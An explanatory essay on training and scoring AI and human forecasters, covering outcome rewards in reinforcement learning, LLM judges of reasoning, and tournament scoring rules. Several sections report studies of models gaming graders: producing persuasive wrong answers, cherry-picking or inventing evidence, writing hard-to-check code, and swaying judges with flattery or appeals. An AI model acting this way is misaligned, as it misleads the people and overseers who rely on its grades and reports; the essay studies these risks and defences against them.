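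In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely. Suppose a model gives four forecasts of an event that does not happen, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
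| 10% | −0.01 | +0.165 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.135 |
| 40% | −0.16 | +0.015 |
| 70% | −0.49 | −0.315 |

The algorithm makes the first three answers more likely and the last one less likely, in proportion to the final column. It adjusts the likelihood of every word in an answer, including the reasoning, without identifying which words led to a good forecast. A pointless remark in the 10% answer therefore becomes more likely too. Over thousands of questions, pointless remarks should appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so the effects roughly cancel. But checking a base rate becomes more common if it tends to improve the forecast. Rewarding outcomes can therefore improve reasoning that nobody reads, but only where the reasoning affects the forecast.

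This is a simple version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. Standard GRPO also divides the final column by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can spoil a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a model answers twice, with 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% answer does better by 0.01. If it happens, the 10% answer does better by 0.19. On average, the 10% answer does better by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better answer +1 and the worse answer −1 in both cases. The 0% answer then gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

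### Rewarding outcomes alone

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, when they trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was again the negative Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. In one answer, the model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some traces mixed Chinese with English or became gibberish.

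For longer runs on about 110,000 questions, the team added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and an optional bonus for the quality of the explanation, so the reward covered a little more than the outcome. Combining seven forecasts from their best model gave a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

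Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained models on questions without listed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. Its reward is

2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The combined reward adds one point for a right answer to a version of the Brier score. Without that point, a model with a 10% chance of being right would earn only 0.01 on average by guessing and stating that probability. Models trained without it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with 4% under the combined reward. Rewarding only right answers led to badly overstated probabilities. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions. It also improved by 44% on a test of whether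 a trader could profit from contradictions between its forecasts. The training did not reward consistency, so training on outcomes improved at least one checkable part of the model's reasoning.

Newer systems also learn to do their own research. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that forecasts improved over eight days of training on live questions with the negative Brier score as the reward. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. They based the reward on the Brier score, with penalties for invalid answers and tool calls. On the FutureX benchmark, the model's Brier score, summed over all possible answers, improved from 0.612 to 0.528. The team swapped the evidence that trained and untrained models had gathered and found that training had improved both the searching and the probabilities.

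Outcome rewards can also change how models write in ways that have little to do with accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule. All five rules are strictly proper, but they differ in how heavily they penalize errors at different probabilities. For example, Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The table gives response lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

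| Reward | Average length | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 363 | 0.168 |
| Logarithmic | 454 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 790 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 1,089 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 2,692 | 0.173 |
| No training | 663 | 0.186 |

No rule rewarded length, yet of the five trained models, the one with the longest responses had the worst score. Its responses were about seven times as long as those of the model with the shortest. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so another run might have produced different lengths. Still, a developer can't assume that a model trained on outcomes will give fuller explanations, or that longer explanations indicate better training.

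Outcome rewards are limited because each question supplies only one outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would fly a spacecraft successfully by June 2024. It did, so training rewards a forecast of 99% more than one of 70%, even if 70% was the better forecast at the time. Training on many similar questions would correct this, but some events, such as presidential elections, are rare. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

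### Supply-chain forecasts before and after training

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a model's reasoning can change without being graded, in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict whether an index of supply disruption for a country or a type of product would jump in the next month, meaning rise by at least one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. The prompt gave the current index, the previous month's change, the rise needed to count as a jump and recent news. They trained the model on 4,972 questions and tested it on 452 later ones.

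The reward was the logarithmic score alone, so the brief explanation that the prompt asked for did not affect it. After training, the team had an LLM judge mark whether each of six behaviours was present in the model's reasoning on the test questions.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the index as a random process | 48% | 100% |
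| States a forecasting model, such as a continuing trend | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

The Brier score fell from 0.143 to 0.079, while GPT-5 scored 0.120. Always forecasting the training set's average rate of 14.9% would have scored 0.095, so a model could have made three quarters of the improvement by learning only how rare jumps are. The increase in base-rate use is therefore unsurprising, and the result may not carry over to questions without such a clear base rate.

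The judge recorded whether a behaviour was present, not how well the model did it. In the published example, the trained model assumes that the index will rise by as much as it did last month and calls this a random walk, although the expected change in an ordinary random walk is zero. The model also tries assuming zero expected change and gets a probability of 16%, close to the base rate, but settles on 30%. A judge following the six-item list would give this trace nearly full marks. The trained model also seems to write more, which gives it more chances to show each behaviour.

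Training on outcomes changed the reasoning, mostly towards habits that forecasters recommend. The study can't show that these habits produced the better forecasts, because the team did not edit or remove the reasoning to see whether the probabilities changed.

### Marking the steps

In mathematics, researchers have long been able to reward the working as well as the answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both approaches on school word problems. Models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on feedback about each step. But to get the reasoning right, models had to be trained on feedback about each step or on feedback from a model that imitated it. Among correct answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best result, to 3.4%.

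In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one grader on those labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems and the answer grader for 72%. The experiment used the grades only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

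Steps in a forecast are harder to grade than steps in mathematics, which are usually right or wrong when written. A forecaster might write that a ceasefire is 40% likely, that it would help the government, and that the government's chance of surviving is therefore 65%. A grader can check the arithmetic and the quotations, but has no answer key for the 40% or for how much a ceasefire would help. Even if the government falls, that doesn't prove the 65% wrong.

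Ideally, a step's reward would equal how much it improves the expected final score. Suppose the evidence so far justifies 50%, and one more search will reveal a poll that justifies either 80% or 20%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the search should earn a reward of 0.09. But to calculate this reward, a grader must know which probabilities the evidence justifies, and a grader who knew that could make the forecast without the AI.

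A right answer is also much weaker evidence of good reasoning in forecasting than in mathematics or coding. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* argues that a model can rarely solve a mathematics or coding problem without sound steps, while a forecaster can earn a high reward by being confident and lucky. It proposes having LLM judges reward the reasoning too, perhaps after learning from experts' comparisons of pairs of rationales. It also suggests rewarding accurate answers to related questions, such as who will lead the October polls in an election, which would give the trainer more outcomes to check.

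### Rewarding forecasting rationales directly

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao et al., 2026) tests rewarding the reasoning itself. The agent searches the web and periodically writes notes on its current probabilities, its evidence and what to look for next. It then discards the raw search results and continues from the notes. An LLM judge, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch of work without knowing the outcome.

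The rubric covers the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the notes. Each area has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points, and the reward is the total divided by 30. A stretch with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets a reward of −1 instead. The reward does not depend on outcomes.

Chai and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, using both GRPO and PPO. PPO is a related algorithm that learns to predict rewards and compares each result with its prediction. They also trained an ordinary agent without the notes, rewarding it with one grade for its whole forecast. The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 short-term Polymarket questions. For the two agents graded on the whole forecast, the scores in the last column are derived from their reported gap to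 the market price.

| Training | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Ordinary agent, whole forecast graded, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Ordinary agent, whole forecast graded, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Agent with notes, trained on examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Agent with notes, each stretch graded, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Agent with notes, each stretch graded, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
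| Market price | | 0.134 |

The best version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205. This shows that a model trained to satisfy a judge of reasoning can also become a better forecaster. But most of the improvement on Polymarket came before any reinforcement learning. Adding the notes lowered the score from 0.221 to 0.193, and training on examples lowered it to 0.162. Rewarding the reasoning then lowered it by a further 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. Both gains could be luck, because if two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on events with a 20% chance, the standard error of the difference between their scores over 126 questions is about 0.011. The improvement on ForecastBench with PPO, from 0.192 to 0.151, is more convincing.

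The ordinary agent trained with PPO got worse on Polymarket, even though its reward came from the same rubric. Chai and colleagues suggest that grading each stretch gives the model more precise feedback than grading the whole forecast once. That is plausible, but the agents with notes also started from a model already trained on examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the grading from that of the earlier training.

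The rewarded models' reasoning also grew longer, from 32,700 tokens per forecast to 38,000 under PPO and 41,200 under GRPO. The GRPO increase was 26%, with almost no gain on Polymarket. The extra length could reflect more careful work, or the judge could have given longer answers higher scores for their length.

The main comparisons leave out the most useful test, which is to train the same agent on the same questions with an outcome reward. Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor training signal because, in 150 attempts at 30 questions, forecasts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether outcomes fail to reveal bad reasoning or the errors they marked don't matter much to accuracy. If the errors don't matter much, rewarding their absence would be a weak way to improve forecasts.

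### How selection favours style

A grader that prefers long texts changes a model's writing even if it also has some preference for accuracy. Among human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, ratings of rationales had a correlation of 0.62 with length and 0.07 with accuracy. Suppose someone collects 100 rationales like these and keeps the one with the highest rating. If all three measures follow a joint normal distribution, the top rating will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in anything else is that number times its correlation with the ratings:

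length: 0.62 × 2.51 ≈ 1.56 standard deviations

accuracy: 0.07 × 2.51 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

A rationale 1.56 standard deviations above average in length is longer than about 94% of the others, while a forecast 0.18 above average in accuracy is more accurate than about 57%. Choosing from 10,000 rationales instead of 100 would raise the gains to about 2.4 standard deviations in length and 0.27 in accuracy, so the larger pool would mostly yield longer text.

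Even 0.18 is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that higher ratings go with better forecasts along the whole scale. Those ratings separated good forecasts from bad ones only near the bottom.

Training could do worse than selection for two reasons. First, selection can only pick from what people have already written, while training makes the favoured features more common and then searches again among the new answers. After enough rounds, the model may write in ways that no forecaster in the original sample did. Second, the small correlation between ratings and accuracy could disappear or turn negative, because a model rewarded for length can add words without finding any new information.

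### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported what looked like a clear case of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people approve of, usually through a model that predicts their approval. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or programs written to solve a set problem. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

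The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On the reading questions, Wen and colleagues found that models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and made arguments that were consistent but untrue. On the programming task, models wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people thought to run. An AI forecaster could defend a bad probability in the same ways, by citing only the polls that support it or describing a coincidence as a cause.

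These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the 24.1% figure comes from a faulty experiment and isn't reliable evidence of the normal effect of such training.

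Other studies have demonstrated parts of the problem. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning with persuasion as the reward made even small models significantly more persuasive. LLM judges are also easy to influence. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether adding persuasive remarks to solutions of mathematics problems raised the grades given by four judges on six benchmarks. Appeals to consistency raised grades in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, appeals to authority in 18, flattery in 16 and pity in 7. Those problems had definite answers, whereas a judge of forecasts has less to check the remarks against and so may be easier to sway.

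Neither study trained a forecaster against a judge, so they show that the ingredients exist but not how often ordinary training would combine them. Training a model against a grader of its reasoning can hide a fault instead of removing it.

### Defences against gaming the grade

The simplest defence is to use the reasoning grade only for evaluation, not for training. The supply-chain result is informative because the judge's marks had no influence on the model, so the model can't have learned to use base rates more in order to score well with that judge. If the team had rewarded base rates, the same increase would mainly have shown that the training worked.

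*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) also grades reasoning only for evaluation. It gives separate scores for the outcome, the sources cited and whether the forecaster identified the events that later proved important. Agents that could search for news got 68.8% of questions right, but 64.4% when they also had to draw a graph of causes, which the reasoning score requires. Among forecasts with graphs, the correct ones tended to identify more of the key events. The drop in accuracy suggests that asking for graphs doesn't improve the answers. Keeping the scores separate lets developers see both results. If they saw only the link between key events and correct forecasts, they might start rewarding graphs.

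This defence gradually fails if developers use the grade to choose between models. Picking the trained version with the highest reasoning grade out of ten is also selection, though it is weak. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Repeating the choice every week for a year makes the selection much stronger.

Another defence is to rotate judges, so that a model can't adapt to the quirks of one. This should help with quirks that the judges don't share, but not with preferences they have in common, and the evidence suggests that they have several. Every judge tested in *Can You Trick the Grader?* was swayed by persuasion, and in the study of human rights cases, LLM judges agreed with one another much more than with trained people. A better use of a second judge is to leave it out of training and compare its grades with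 the training judge's. If the training judge's grades keep rising while the second judge's stay flat, the model is probably learning to suit the training judge's preferences. If both rise, the reasoning may have improved, or the model may have found a weakness that the judges share.

Only outcomes can show whether higher grades mean better forecasts. A developer can keep some questions out of training and compare the grades with the Brier scores as those questions resolve. If grades rise while Brier scores stay flat or worsen, that would be a reason to stop training. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, this check would have flagged the ordinary agent trained with PPO, whose Polymarket score worsened from 0.221 to 0.238. But the experiment had only 126 questions, and under the same assumptions as before, detecting a gap of 0.017 with 80% probability takes about 400 independent questions.

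Their Polymarket questions resolve within two or three days, so a developer could collect 400 in a few weeks. But a judge that rewards useful habits on next-day football matches and share prices may reward different habits on a war or an election two years away. A developer would most want to reward the reasoning on those long-range questions, where outcomes arrive too slowly to check the judge.

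## Combining a reasoning grade with an outcome score

An organiser can add the outcome score and the reasoning grade together. The Good Judgment Project did this for its hybrid group, whose members were not detectably less accurate than people judged on accuracy alone. But adding a grade can give forecasters a reason to report a probability they don't believe, depending on what the grader sees.

### What a mixed score does to honest reporting

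Suppose again that a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and reports q, for an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Now the organiser adds a reasoning grade R(q), which depends on the reported probability and has a weight of w. The forecaster wants to maximise

wR(q) − (q − p)² − p(1 − p),

and the best report is

q = p + wR′(q)/2,

where R′(q) is how fast the grade rises as the reported probability rises.

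Suppose a judge gives higher grades to higher forecasts of this event, at a rate that makes wR′ equal to 0.1. The best-scoring report is then 0.05 above the forecaster's actual belief, so a forecaster who believes 70% should report 75%. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025 but raises the weighted grade by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A small weight does little harm, because halving w halves the shift and cuts the Brier loss by three quarters.

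Judges who have to decide whether the reasons justify the probability will probably compare it with the probability they would have given themselves. If the grade is 1 minus the squared distance from the judge's own estimate j, the best report becomes

q = (p + wj)/(1 + w).

With w = 1, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and expects the judge to think it is 30% likely should report 50%. The forecaster has to guess the judge's opinion, but a public market price makes that fairly easy. This kind of grade does the most damage when a forecaster knows something the judge doesn't.

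Hiding the probability from the grader, as the Good Judgment Project did, makes R′ zero, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the grader then can't judge whether the reasons support the probability. Forecasters can also still spend time polishing their rationales instead of looking for evidence.

If the grader does see the number, forecasters can change their stated reasons instead of the forecast. Someone whose private tip suggests 60%, but who can cite only past cases that suggest 10%, can lower the forecast or find other reasons that seem to support 60%. If finding reasons is easy, as it is for a language model, they will keep the 60% and rewrite the reasons. The outcome score then still measures accuracy, but readers can learn little from the grade about how the forecaster reached the number.

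Even with separate prizes for reasoning and outcomes, a forecaster who wants both will trade one against the other, and w becomes the rate at which they do so. A pass mark for reasoning works better, because forecasters comfortably above it gain nothing by shading their forecasts. It also fits the evidence that reasoning grades are better at identifying weak forecasts than at ranking good ones.

### Paying for what readers learn

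Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a reward that combines reasoning and outcomes more directly. It pays for a rationale according to how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from r to s and the outcome is o, the rationale earns

(r − o)² − (s − o)²,

averaged over all readers. A rationale that persuades people but makes them less accurate gets a negative score.

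A writer who believes p has an expected reward of (r − p)² − (s − p)², which is highest when the reader ends up at p. But readers often move only part of the way towards the number a rationale argues for. If readers start at 40% and move halfway, a writer who believes 60% does best by arguing for 80%, because that moves them to 60%.

This reward also gives no credit for a good explanation if its readers already hold the right probability. It is no faster or less noisy than an outcome score, because it can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and that outcome is the same for all readers of a rationale.

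### Weighing a grade against a track record

An organiser can also use the reasoning grade as evidence of a newcomer's skill, without paying forecasters for it, and rely on it less as the newcomer builds a track record.

Suppose that skill has a variance of 1 across forecasters, and that a person's average reasoning grade has a correlation of 0.5 with skill. The 0.5 is close to the best automated score's correlation with measured accuracy. Suppose also that luck on each question has a variance of 25, so its standard deviation is five times that of skill.

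Knowing the grade reduces the uncertainty about a forecaster's skill from 1 to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The average of n scores has a noise variance of 25/n. The best estimate of skill is a weighted average of the track record and the skill that the grade predicts, in which the track record gets a weight of

0.75 / (0.75 + 25/n).

| Resolved questions | Weight of the track record | Weight of the grade's prediction |
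|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 77% |
| 25 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% |
| 250 | 88% | 12% |

Suppose a forecaster's reasoning grade is two standard deviations above average, which predicts skill 1 unit above average, but their results are 0.4 below average. The best estimate of their skill is 0.40 above average after 25 questions, and 0.24 below average after 250 questions with the same average result.

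In this example, the grade is worth about as much as eight resolved questions. A grade with a correlation of c is worth 25c²/(1 − c²) resolved questions, so a grade with a correlation of 0.2 is worth only about one.

The assumed variance of 25 is plausible but may be too high. If luck has a variance of k, people's scores on two separate sets of n questions should correlate at n/(n + k). In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied 547 paid online workers who answered an average of 55 questions each. The workers' scores in the first and second halves of the tournament correlated at 0.54, which implies a k of about 23.

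*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.74 between forecasters' scores on random halves of about 21 questions each in Good Judgment Project data. That implies a k of only about 8, which would make the same grade worth between two and three questions. But the correlation between seasons was about 0.45, so skill probably changes over time, and an old track record deserves less weight than the formula gives it.

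The formula also assumes that errors in the grade are unrelated to luck in the track record. A grader who knows the outcomes may give lucky forecasters better grades, and the estimate would then count the same luck twice.

### Other early signs of skill

Some ways of identifying good forecasters early take less work than grading their reasoning. Himmelstein and colleagues used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the tournament IARPA ran after ACE. Before the first season, in 2018, volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The second season used a shorter set of tests.

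The tests helped at first, but past performance became the better predictor after only 20 questions had resolved. Early in the first season, the most useful part of past performance was how many forecasts a person had made. Accuracy became more useful after about 40 questions.

The test results alone had correlations of 0.22 and 0.21 with accuracy on later questions in the two seasons. Past performance had correlations of 0.41 and 0.55, and adding the tests to it didn't help. The tests were more useful for weighting a crowd's forecasts. In the first season, weighting by test results improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.239 (on the 0 to 2 scale), almost as much as weighting by past performance did (0.238). The gain from the tests was much smaller in the second season.

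Atanasov and Himmelstein compared a wider range of indicators among 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. The table shows how strongly some of these indicators were associated with accuracy on other questions. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the indicator tended to be more accurate.

| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
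| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Small updates | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Tests of fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | −0.13 |

The study left out the text of rationales because its forecasters had no particular incentive to write them. People's behaviour was far more informative than their descriptions of themselves. Closeness to the crowd's forecast is especially useful because an organiser can measure it as soon as several people have answered. It works because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, but it undervalues people who disagree with the crowd and are right. It would also be easy to exploit if it were rewarded, since anyone who can see the crowd's forecast can copy it.

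### Questions that resolve in decades or never

Forecasters can't build a track record on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For such questions, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each to predict the other's median forecast. If one team predicts 4% and the other's median is 6%, the first team's squared error is 0.0004, and both teams can learn that score within days.

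Honesty can be the best strategy here too. If a team expects the other to study the question carefully and answer honestly, its own best answer is almost its only guide to what the other will say. But if each team expects the other to answer 50% to every question, answering 50% is also the best strategy. The organiser therefore needs rules that prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing.

Even then, a team with unusual information should leave it out of its prediction, because the other team doesn't have it. The three propose also asking each team for its own forecast, where it can use that information, though the reciprocal score doesn't reward it for doing so. They call such scores a silver standard, and would trust them only where the scores reduce noise or bias or help predict outcomes that someone can check.

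The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute designed the tournament's four stages to reward both accurate predictions and persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

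*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion, despite the incentives. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Some participants later blamed fatigue, or the difficulty of discussing complicated questions in comment threads. Many may also have known the main arguments already. The result shows that people paid to persuade each other may still fail, but not that their rationales were bad.

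Short-term outcomes haven't settled the disagreement either. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Reciprocal scores seem to favour the less worried side. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because participants with low estimates may have found the group's views easier to predict. People tend to assume that others agree with them, and just over half the participants were superforecasters, who were generally less worried.

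In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This turns part of the disagreement into forecasts that can be scored against outcomes, though it doesn't settle who is right about 2100.

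### Whether the reasons are worth more than the number

A cofounder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, argued in a 2024 essay that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers. FutureSearch offers clients forecasts with explicit reasons, so the author has a commercial interest in this view.

The essay attributes the shortage of good explanations to tournament incentives. A tournament needs dozens of questions to identify its best forecasters, so entrants do better by roughly answering one more question than by understanding one thoroughly. The author spent half a day on a Supreme Court case that had seemed easy and was still finding improvements hours later, and few entrants can do that for 30 or 50 questions.

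The essay recommends publishing facts with links to their sources, reasons that people on opposing sides have worked out together, and models whose numbers readers can change. It notes that Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.182 on AI questions, compared with 0.11 overall, and argues that explanations matter even more where forecasts are weak. A model can also stay useful for longer than a bare probability because readers can update its inputs. For example, if a forecast from 2022 depends on the price of computing power, a reader can put in today's price.

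These are good reasons to want explanations, but the essay relies mostly on the author's experience and on published forecasts that come with little explanation. It doesn't test whether people given facts, reasons and models make better decisions than people given only a probability.

The first argument for scoring outcomes alone is fairness. Tetlock and colleagues describe tournaments as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. A reasoning grade makes tournaments less fair because someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning. It will penalise forecasters who are right for reasons the judges don't recognise and reward those who write well. Reputation is also a poor guide. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, in which fame correlated with overconfidence at 0.33.

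This argument is strong when many questions resolve soon, but it doesn't help much with a question about 2100 or when readers want an explanation. An organisation that wants both accuracy and explanations could use a tournament to find good forecasters, then pay some of them to spend several days on one important question. That would remove the time pressure criticised in the essay without asking judges to decide who forecasts well.

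### Which combination suits which use

When selecting forecasters, an organiser should give the track record more weight as questions resolve, and use the reasoning grade mainly for newcomers. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect accuracy to be the most useful measure in a company tournament with short-term questions. In an open tournament with long-range questions, they expect closeness to the crowd's forecasts to be the most useful at first. The organiser of an open tournament could also use reasoning grades, partly to identify good forecasters who disagree with the crowd.

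Paying forecasters requires more caution because rewards change their behaviour. The main payment should depend on a proper outcome score. If readers also need explanations, the organiser can pay a fixed fee for every rationale that meets a minimum standard, and hide the forecaster's probability from whoever judges the rationale.

No prize depends on the feedback, so the grader can safely see the probability and comment, for example, that the reasons seem to support 20% rather than 5%. Forecasters should get these comments before the question resolves. They should get their Brier scores as soon as it resolves, because late scores may have held back the Good Judgment Project's process group.

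Someone screening a single forecast has no outcome to score, so the grader needs to see both the probability and the reasons. The screener should use grades only to set aside the worst forecasts, then check the arithmetic and sources of any that matter. If forecasters lose money when a screener rejects their work, they again have an incentive to report a probability different from the one they believe.

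An adviser to a decision-maker can take a combined probability from forecasters with good track records and separately choose the rationale that best helps readers understand what could change the forecast. If the combined probability is 12% but the chosen rationale supports 30%, the adviser should point out the disagreement. On a question about 2100, the adviser can present each side's best reasons, along with questions that resolve sooner and would show which side is closer to the truth.
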